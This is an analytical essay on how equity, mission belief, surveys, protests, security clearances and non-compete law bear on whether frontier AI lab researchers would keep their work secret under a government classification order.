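Suppose the engineer with $6 million in unvested shares has a 30% chance of being caught, which would cost her the shares and $2 million in future earnings. Her expected cost is 0.3 × ($6 million + $2 million), or $2.4 million. Three years later, all the shares have vested and she has sold them. If the lab has granted her no more, her expected cost falls to 0.3 × $2 million, or $0.6 million. The deterrent has shrunk by three-quarters, although she is bound by the same contract and probably knows more secrets.

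Labs can slow this decline by granting new shares each year, so that a valued employee always has something to lose. They can also raise the chance of detection, which matters just as much. If that chance were only 5%, as it might be for a secret passed on in conversation, the engineer's expected cost would be $0.4 million even before any more of her shares vested. The timing of a share sale also matters. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that Xuechen Li copied its files on the day he completed his share sale.

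An engineer who resigns to join a competitor faces a different calculation. She is certain to forfeit the $6 million, but the competitor can compensate her. An offer of $5 million in new shares would leave her $1 million worse off, while $7 million would leave her $1 million better off. Competitors have good reason to bid this high for someone who knows how a leading lab trains its models. Unvested shares therefore raise what a rival must pay to hire an employee, but may not stop her from leaving.

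Nobody compensates an employee who gives information to a journalist, a regulator or the public, so shares discourage those disclosures much more than they discourage a move to a competitor. The company would benefit more from the reverse, because its training methods are worth most to competitors. The arrangement is also bad for the public, which has the strongest claim to hear about dangers.

The formula assumes that employees weigh only money, but some already have enough of it. According to jhallard, a surprising fraction of the core researchers at frontier labs are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they care less about another million than about mission, prestige and interesting problems. The financial deterrent may be weak for them even when the sums are huge. They could also afford to leave a lab that the government had taken over.

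### Whether pay buys out the wish to publish

Scientists traditionally want to publish because they believe in sharing results and because they earn their reputations that way. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 2004), the best-known attempt to put a monetary value on this wish, examines whether scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them publish.

To test whether scientists would give up some salary for permission to publish, Stern collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before choosing a position. Many had several offers. If a firm that allowed publishing and a firm that forbade it had both made offers to the same biologist, her ability could not explain the difference in salary. Comparing average salaries across firms would be misleading because firms that allow publication tend to attract better scientists, who earn more. Openness could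 then appear to raise pay even if every scientist would accept a lower salary for it.

Comparing the offers each person received, Stern found that science-friendly jobs paid less, with pay roughly 20 to 25 percent lower where the employer allowed publishing. The pattern held when he left out offers from universities, but it did not appear in a simple comparison across all the offers. The sample was small and came from a single field, so the exact percentage is less certain than the direction.

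Later work suggests that the preference varies a good deal. For *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach surveyed American doctoral students in science and engineering who were close to entering the job market, and asked how much more a firm that forbade publishing would have to pay than one that allowed it. Some students wanted a large premium, and others wanted little or nothing. The question was hypothetical, whereas Stern had real offers, but the survey covered far more people and fields. An average discount like Stern's can therefore combine scientists who care intensely about publishing with others who barely care.

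Frontier labs pay far more than either study suggests they need to. If a researcher would accept 25% less in return for freedom to publish, a closed lab would have to pay her about $267,000 to match an open job at $200,000. Anthropic's average cost per employee is more than four times that. Labs also offer computing power that hardly any university can match, so a researcher may be giving up publication in exchange for better research as well as money.

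This probably explains why labs can recruit people who would rather publish, though it does not mean those people have stopped wanting to. Another raise matters less to a researcher who is already rich, so her wish to publish may start to influence her decisions again. When Miles Brundage left his post as OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness in October 2024, he wrote that outside the company he would have "more of an ability to publish freely". Complaints about publication rules at Google DeepMind also suggest that researchers there still want to publish.

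Some of the people who cared most about openness have also left the labs, and others never applied. The remaining researchers' acceptance of secrecy is therefore weak evidence of how researchers in general would respond to a classification order, especially one that covered universities. Academic researchers would face the same restriction without the salary, the shares or the computing power.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

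Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which most of them had not expected when they joined. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the terms that month. Employees could not even acknowledge that the promise existed, and those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose their vested equity. This equity consisted of units that entitled them to part of OpenAI's profits, and for many employees it was worth millions of dollars.

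Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, resigned that April and refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, and he expected to lose it. According to Fortune (2024), he later described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish.

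Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on X the day after Piper's article appeared. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said that the provision should never have been in the documents, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed.

A few days later Vox published some of the documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the employees' equity, and those papers included the powers to cancel it. A letter to departing staff said they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. OpenAI had given some of them as little as seven days to sign the exit agreement itself. The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from share sales, and their equity would be worth little if they could never sell it.

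OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticize the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the terms from its exit papers. The reversal came less than a week after the first article.

Former employees who believed the threat to their equity had good reason to stay silent, although OpenAI's defenders can fairly point out that nobody lost any. The agreement was also confidential, so people considering a job at OpenAI could not easily learn of it from those who had left.

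By ordinary standards, these signatures showed little consent. Employees had already earned their equity when the company made keeping it conditional on a new promise, and refusing could cost a family most of its savings. A person who signs under those conditions is mostly protecting what already belongs to her, and her silence afterward is closer to obedience out of fear than to willing acceptance.

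The episode does not discredit the ordinary confidentiality agreements that OpenAI's employees signed when they joined, which the company left in force. Kokotajlo objected to losing his freedom to criticize the company, which is different from revealing how it trained its models. Standard Form 312 does not forbid cleared employees to criticize the government, so on this point OpenAI had asked its staff to give up more than the state normally asks.

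### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six, including all the current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little obligation to share it, and have strong financial reasons not to. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because those laws cover illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal.

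They asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

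The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. They wanted to disclose confidential information about risks publicly only as a last resort, once the company had failed to provide an adequate channel for reporting it. Thirteen people cannot speak for thousands, but this group included some of the labs' sharpest internal critics, and even they distinguished between hiding a training method and hiding a danger. Researchers who make that distinction would have a similar objection to classification if it covered evidence of danger and left them nobody to tell.

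### Belief in the mission

Anthropic has written its mission into its corporate charter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. It also plans to issue employees a special class of shares with a vote on a few matters but no claim to money.

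Some people clearly choose labs partly for such reasons. Brundage said that OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. jhallard recalls that OpenAI drew leading researchers in its early years without offering much financial reward, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety when leaving looked like a poor financial decision. These examples are all founders and early staff. Someone who joined a trillion-dollar company in 2026 may have had other motives, and may not know how much each one mattered.

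Belief in the mission gives employees a reason to keep secrets from competitors. If a researcher thinks her lab is more careful than the others, she may expect that sharing its methods would help less careful labs catch up. She may also think that publishing any powerful technique would shorten the time available to make AI safe. On this reasoning, secrecy protects the public, and the money it earns the company is a side effect or a way to pay for the safety work.

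The same belief can justify disclosure. A researcher who joined to benefit humanity owes the company loyalty only while it serves that goal. If she comes to think the lab is hiding a serious danger, the mission gives her a reason to speak out. Staff who believe in the mission may therefore guard a lab's methods more faithfully than people who came for the pay, but they are also more likely to turn against it in public if they lose confidence in its leaders.

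A government could in principle gain the same kind of acceptance. A researcher who keeps a method secret because she thinks it is dangerous has the same reason to do so when an agency asks. But her answer would depend on whether she trusted the agency's aims and judgment, and she could believe in her lab's mission without trusting the agency.

Belief and self-interest are hard to separate when both favor staying. An employee who thinks her lab must win the race for humanity's sake also gets richer if it wins. Resignations are more informative because the person gives something up.

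### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote in a post viewed more than 115 million times. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

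Coxon's sacrifice makes his sincerity more credible, since he could have waited eight weeks and left with part of his shares, but it is not evidence for his prediction. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized him for offering no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. A confidentiality agreement would have made such evidence legally risky to publish. Secrecy therefore disadvantages everyone outside the lab, because an insider can say he is alarmed but may not be free to show why.

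David Robinson left OpenAI in early October after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

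Much of Robinson's equity had vested by the time he resigned, so he probably gave up a smaller share of what he had been promised than Coxon did. Neither man's warning, as reported, revealed a training method. Both seem to have rejected their employers' approach to safety but kept the technical secrets. OpenAI also appears to treat criticism and disclosure differently. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, but nobody has linked those dismissals to Robinson's departure.

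Others share these fears and have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both spoke publicly, under their own names, while working there. So at least at Anthropic in 2026, a senior employee could voice severe doubts without resigning, which makes staff's continued silence about technical methods look more like a choice.

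Belief in a mission does not always lead lab employees to oppose the state. Some have resigned over military contracts, including Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). But in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They therefore do not object to state power over AI as such, though they might still refuse to let the state decide what they may publish.

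## What surveys and protests show about researchers' attitudes to the state

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking researchers at frontier labs whether they would accept a government order classifying their work. People who expect resistance rely on surveys about military projects and on employees' protests against particular contracts. This is good evidence that many researchers distrust the military, but much weaker evidence that they object to state secrecy itself.

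### Surveys from 2019 to 2021

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports the closest survey, from spring 2020. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 replies. Asked how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, about 38% of those who answered felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

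Only 4% of the people invited replied, and they may have had unusual views. Some invitations didn't mention national security and got about the same response, which is mildly reassuring.

In one question, respondents chose which possible drawbacks to Defense Department projects they personally found compelling, from a list that included "security clearance and classification requirements". The most common choice was discomfort with how the military might use the work. Of the 17 people who felt negative about such projects, only one chose clearance and classification, and people who felt positive chose it significantly more often. It seems that people open to military work saw the secrecy rules as a practical nuisance, while those opposed to it mostly had moral objections to the work itself.

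The 17 might still have objected to classification. Someone who would refuse a project on moral grounds has little reason to care about its secrecy rules. The question also concerned projects that people could turn down, and staff would have no such choice if a government classified their lab's existing research. When respondents described the drawbacks in their own words, limits on publishing and other constraints on research came second, after the fear of doing harm.

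Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they described a hypothetical Defense Department contract to each respondent and varied its purpose. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat, 8 were willing. The groups are tiny, but the difference is large, and distrust of the department cannot explain it, because the department was the customer in both cases. Very few respondents said they would resign or protest publicly over a contract they disliked. More said they would avoid the project or raise concerns with a superior.

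The answers about trust better support the idea that researchers treat companies and the state differently. More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest. Only a minority trusted the US military or the US government to do so, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. Respondents therefore trusted the company they knew more than companies in general. Familiarity may also improve attitudes to the state, since people who had worked on Defense Department projects felt more positive about them. However, people who already liked the department may have been more willing to take that work.

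Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in autumn 2019 and received 524 replies, a response rate of 17%. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), respondents gave the US military an average of 0.73 for handling AI in the public interest. The American public had given it 1.56 in an earlier survey. Respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies. They came from several countries, which may explain part of the gap with the American public.

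In the same survey, a strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication, so most respondents did not object to every limit on publishing. They might have been less willing to support review by an intelligence agency, which the question did not cover. The survey also found that 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign over work on lethal autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision.

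CSET later compared its results with a 2021 RAND survey of software engineers. RAND received 1,178 replies, from about 1% of the people it had invited. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

All three surveys predate ChatGPT, and none specifically sampled frontier-lab staff. Most respondents answered when leading companies still published much of their best work, so they had less experience of corporate secrecy to compare with the state's.

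### What newer surveys add

More recent surveys have not filled the gap. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report the views of more than 4,000 AI researchers on the opportunities and risks of AI broadly, in what they think is the largest survey of its kind. They collected the answers in summer 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

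The Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey on AI and national security polled practitioners in that field, nearly half of whom had worked for the Defense Department. Their answers are a poor guide to what an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI would tolerate, though the respondents may know a lot about how classification works.

A fairly simple survey experiment could give a much better answer. Surveyors could describe the same restriction on publishing to two randomly chosen groups of lab researchers, telling one group that the company had imposed it and the other that the government had. Any difference between the groups' answers would be due to who imposed the restriction. The surveyors could then vary how dangerous the unpublished method was and how much the researcher was paid, to see how much each mattered. The answers would still be stated intentions, which researchers might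 not act on.

### Project Maven and the dispute over Claude

Protests are better evidence than surveys of what people will do, at least for those who take part. The best-known example is the protest at Google over Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 and gave Google an 18-month contract. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 tended to support that decision.

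In 2026 the conflict was between the Pentagon and a lab's management. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26. The government then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government first acted against Anthropic.

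Anthropic sued the government and got different results in two cases. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She wrote that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, in a narrower case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold an order, issued under a 2018 procurement law, that excluded Claude from Pentagon systems.

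Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering what to do next. In practice, the company had already lost the Pentagon's classified work. Two weeks before the ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished switching its classified systems to other companies' models.

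### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of February 26. Two days later, the letter had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). By March 10, Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900.

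About half of the signers were anonymous when the total stood at just over 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organizers checked that everyone who signed worked at Google or OpenAI, so the anonymous signatures are probably genuine.

Only a small share of employees had signed the letter by February 28, about 0.3% at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at least 0.9% at OpenAI. These percentages are based on Axios's figures of nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. The Alphabet percentage understates support among AI researchers, because most of the company's employees do other work. Even with an exact count of researchers, we would not know what those who didn't sign thought. Some may have agreed but been afraid to sign, some may have supported the Pentagon, and others may never have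 seen the letter.

In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. All signed in a personal capacity. Employees rarely help a direct competitor in court, especially one that is taking customers from their own companies.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned that month over the company's deal with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human authorization. Other OpenAI researchers publicly criticized the deal but stayed. Sam Altman later apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

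Few people are known to have resigned, although 31% told Zhang and colleagues that they would resign or threaten to. The situations differ, since OpenAI and Google had not announced that they were building autonomous weapons, and some employees may have threatened to leave in private. Still, a government that classified a lab's research should probably expect fewer departures than a survey would predict.

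### The Google letter against classified work

In April, while Google was negotiating to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks, more than 600 employees signed a letter urging CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories, who included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, wanted the company to turn down all classified work for the Pentagon, not only work on weapons and surveillance.

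The Google employees who opposed classified military work argued mainly that the company couldn't oversee it. The military keeps its classified networks physically separate from the internet, so Google would have no way to monitor what users did with its models there. The employees thought this left "trust us" as the only safeguard against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

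The employees objected that the state would hide from them how it used their work, which is different from the secrecy a researcher's contract requires. They were not asking to publish anything. A researcher could willingly keep a training method secret for life and still refuse to give it to an agency that would not say how it would be used. Even researchers with clearances might be unable to find out, because classification limits people to the information their own jobs require.

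Google signed the deal anyway, accepting terms that allow use for "any lawful purpose". The letter had about 1,000 signatures by then, Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the agreement "shameful". He wrote that Google could not veto particular uses and had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

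The company's own secrecy also angered some staff. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it, and that it felt as if Google had acted "in the dark". Researchers who tolerate confidentiality about training methods may therefore resent the company for hiding decisions about what their work is for.

The protest failed where the one in 2018 had succeeded, but its failure does not show that employees had come to accept military work. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed to similar terms, which gave Google a defense and left researchers who quit in protest with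 fewer places to go.

### Objections to use, coercion, the administration and secrecy

The table sets out the main collective actions and what the people involved wanted.

| Action | Signers | What they asked for | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands at Google | An end to Google's work on the project | Use in war |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February–March 2026 | 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI by February 28; nearly 900 in all by March 10 | Refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Use, and pressure on companies |
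| Court brief, March 2026 | More than 30 at Google and OpenAI | A ruling for Anthropic | Punishment of a company |
| Letter on classified work, April 2026 | More than 600 at Google, later about 1,000 | Refusal of all classified military work | Uses that staff cannot see |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 by July 28, mostly at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Government help in building tools to pace AI | Risks from fast development |

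Most of the recorded objections are to particular uses of research, so they would apply to some classification orders but not others. A researcher who refuses to help select bombing targets has a reason to resist if the government classifies her work to build weapons, but that objection gives her no reason to resist if it classifies a method of breaking into hospital computers until engineers can repair them. In the weather experiment, most people were likewise willing to work for the Defense Department when they approved of the purpose.

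"We Will Not Be Divided" is particularly weak evidence of opposition to secrecy. The signers supported Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was already using for classified work, and wanted their own companies to adopt Anthropic's two limits. A lab can keep those limits while its staff hold clearances and protect state secrets.

The signers' objection to coercion is more relevant. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" and claimed that it had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Researchers who resented the treatment of Anthropic might resent a compulsory classification order for the same reason, even if they agreed that the information was dangerous. A request that the lab could refuse might meet much less opposition.

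Attitudes to the state are also hard to separate from attitudes to one government. The Maven protest, the surveys of 2019 and 2020 and the 2026 letters all date from Donald Trump's two terms as president. Judge Lin's ruling gave researchers a specific reason to doubt that Trump's administration would use power over labs fairly. Researchers might respond differently to a law that had bipartisan support in Congress and let an independent body review each order, but nobody has tested this.

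Lab employees also asked for more government involvement in "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development. On July 28, the signers included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A day later the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

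More than three times as many OpenAI employees signed this statement as had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by the end of February. About 24% of the signers were anonymous, compared with about half for the earlier letter. Asking the government for help may simply have felt safer than opposing it, particularly since senior executives had signed too. These signers were also self-selected, and a person could sign both without contradiction.

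### Lab employees who already work with classified systems

Some researchers have accepted state secrecy voluntarily. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide models to the US national laboratories, including Los Alamos. It said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety in nuclear security work. When it announced its Pentagon deal in 2026, it said cleared engineers and safety researchers would be involved.

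OpenAI has a good reason to want cleared researchers. Google employees complained that nobody at the company could see how the military used its models on classified networks. A researcher with a clearance may be able to see some of that use, and can raise problems with officials who could not legally discuss them with uncleared people. A clearance can therefore give someone worried about misuse a means of oversight, although it also bars her from telling most of her colleagues what she has learned.

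Military work is also an established part of the labs' business. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using contract records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. Employees who could not tolerate any contact with classified work would by now have had strong reasons to leave.

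This is decent evidence that a government could staff a classified project with some volunteers from the labs, but it doesn't show much about how everyone else would respond. People apply for a clearance by choice, often for a particular project, and can usually return to unclassified work. An order classifying a lab's core training methods would also apply to engineers who had deliberately avoided such projects.

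### Researchers who could not get a clearance

Many researchers could not comply with such an order even if they wanted to. Only American citizens can hold an ordinary US security clearance. In rare cases an agency can give a noncitizen limited access to particular information below top secret. Naturalized citizens are eligible for a clearance, but close family or financial ties abroad can delay an application or lead to a refusal.

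In the CSET survey, 81% of the respondents who reported their citizenship were US citizens. If a lab's research team had the same makeup, an order covering the whole team would exclude about 19% of its members before any investigation began. The survey is small, dates from 2020 and covers people with AI skills in general, so the figure is only a rough guide. The share of noncitizens at frontier labs could well be higher, because the labs recruit researchers worldwide.

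The effect would depend on how much the government classified. A government-run AI project, which some analysts have proposed, could exclude noncitizens from most frontier research. The National Security Agency's reported request that labs limit cryptography work to a small team would affect far fewer people. Clearance investigations often take months, so even eligible researchers might have to stop work while they waited.

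A classification order could therefore provoke resistance from people with no objection to secrecy. A Canadian engineer would lose access to a classified method even if they agreed it was dangerous. American researchers might object because they were losing colleagues, or because the project could not succeed without those colleagues. A survey about trust in the military would not measure either motive.

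Excluded researchers would still know the methods they had learned or helped to invent. They would have signed no agreement with the government, and some would probably look for work in other countries. Unless Congress passed a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, the government would have to rely largely on the researchers' confidentiality agreements with the lab.

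## What studies of job mobility say about how long a secret lasts

How long a confidentiality agreement keeps a method secret depends on how often the people who know the method change employers and how much they tell their new ones. Economists have measured job changes among engineers fairly well, mostly in older industries, but they have only indirect evidence of what engineers pass on.

### California's ban on non-compete agreements

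Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it keeps someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". It has narrow exceptions, such as allowing a person who sells a business to promise not to compete with the buyer. California's courts ruled in 1971 that employers can't escape the rule by writing another state's law into the contract.

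In some other states, employers have a partial substitute for a non-compete. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can bar someone from a new job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets, even if they never signed a non-compete. In PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that delayed a PepsiCo manager's start at a competitor by several months.

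In Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002), a California appeals court rejected inevitable disclosure as inconsistent with section 16600, as several federal courts in the state had already done, according to Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets*. A senior sales executive had left Schlage, a lock maker, for one of its main competitors. He had signed only a confidentiality agreement, and he had attended important meetings at Schlage after accepting the other job but before telling anyone he was leaving. The court still found no evidence that he had improperly used or disclosed a trade secret, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*.

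A lab in San Francisco can't stop a researcher from joining a rival just because of what she knows. It needs evidence that she has misused a secret or is threatening to.

### Why know-how spreads even when secrets are protected

The law professor Ronald Gilson thought that section 16600, California's rule against non-competes, helped to create Silicon Valley. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Gilson (1999) compared the Valley with Route 128, a cluster of technology companies outside Boston that had fallen behind it. AnnaLee Saxenian, who had studied both regions, credited the Valley's culture, in which engineers moved easily between companies and to startups. Gilson argued that the law had shaped that culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, for reasons that had nothing to do with technology. California's rule dated from the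 1870s, when the state was assembling a legal code from Spanish, Mexican and English sources.

His argument depends on the difference between information, which anyone can send in a document, and tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing the work. Tacit knowledge moves best with the person who has it. An engineer who has spent a year on a large training run knows which early signs of trouble matter and which promising ideas wasted a month. She can use this knowledge at a new company without handing over a file, and may not be able to say which parts belong to her old employer.

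Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements apply in California as they do elsewhere, but breaches are hard to detect or prove. A non-compete avoids this problem by keeping an engineer from joining a rival. Where non-competes are void, as in California, the company has to show what the engineer disclosed, which it usually can't do if the knowledge is tacit.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002) noted in a letter on Gilson's work that firms in Silicon Valley, like firms anywhere, would rather not lose valued employees to competitors. But each firm also gains by hiring from the others. No company would give up non-competes alone, since it would lose staff and get nothing in return, so a ban that covers every company can leave them all better off. Gilson warned that this might not hold in every industry, because weaker protection also reduces the incentive to innovate. He also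 thought that the inevitable disclosure doctrine could undo California's advantage by letting judges, in effect, impose non-competes.

If Gilson is right, the AI industry grew up in a region that succeeded partly because its companies failed to keep their know-how to themselves. But the two regions he compared differed in many ways, and the law may not be why one did better.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

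A better test would be a state that changed its law while everything else stayed the same. Michigan came close in 1985, when a general reform of its antitrust laws apparently repealed by mistake a ban on non-competes that dated from 1905. "We backed our way into it," a Michigan lawyer later told the researchers who studied the change. Non-competes are never mentioned as a reason for the bill in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis.

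*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) uses patents to follow inventors' careers. A patent usually names the inventor's employer, so successive patents owned by different companies suggest a change of job. The sample contained 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. Marx and colleagues compared the trend in job changes in Michigan with the trend in the other states, so that a nationwide boom or recession would not distort the result.

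After the reform, inventors in Michigan changed employers 19.8% less often than the comparison would predict. This estimate excludes inventors at car companies because that industry's ups and downs might have distorted it. The effect was stronger for inventors whose work built heavily on their own company's earlier patents and for those who specialized in a narrow technical field. A speech-recognition scientist, for instance, has far fewer possible employers that don't compete with the current one than a general programmer does.

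The number is somewhat uncertain because many inventors rarely patent, so the data miss some moves and date others poorly. Job moves in Michigan still rose, but more slowly than elsewhere. The direction of the effect is still credible because hardly anyone saw the change coming.

Most frontier AI researchers are narrow specialists, so a non-compete would probably restrict them more than it restricts the average engineer. But even in Michigan, about four-fifths of the expected moves still happened. One of the lawyers said some employers there came to like non-competes less over time, because the agreements gave them a "hiring shield" but took away their "hiring sword", the ability to recruit freely from competitors.

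### Job changes in Silicon Valley's computer industry

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) looked for Gilson's effect in California. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households, to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in the 20 largest metropolitan areas. These men changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. According to the Cato Institute, a man in California's computer industry was 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian.

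Computer clusters elsewhere in California had similarly high rates, which suggests that something about the state contributed, not only the Valley's own culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans. Section 16600 covers every industry, so the law alone can't explain the pattern. Perhaps it matters most where new ideas are valuable enough for companies to compete for the people who have them, which would include AI. Fallick and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence that unenforceable non-competes caused the difference, and that they could not rule out local culture.

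### Stronger trade-secret law and what moves with people

Trade-secret law can also reduce job mobility if courts use the doctrine of inevitable disclosure to block people from taking new jobs. *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, by Png and Samila, compared states whose courts had ruled for or against the doctrine. A precedent against it was associated with 15% more movement of engineers and scientists between employers in the state. The estimate is similar in size to the one from Michigan, although the two studies measured the effects of different laws in different ways.

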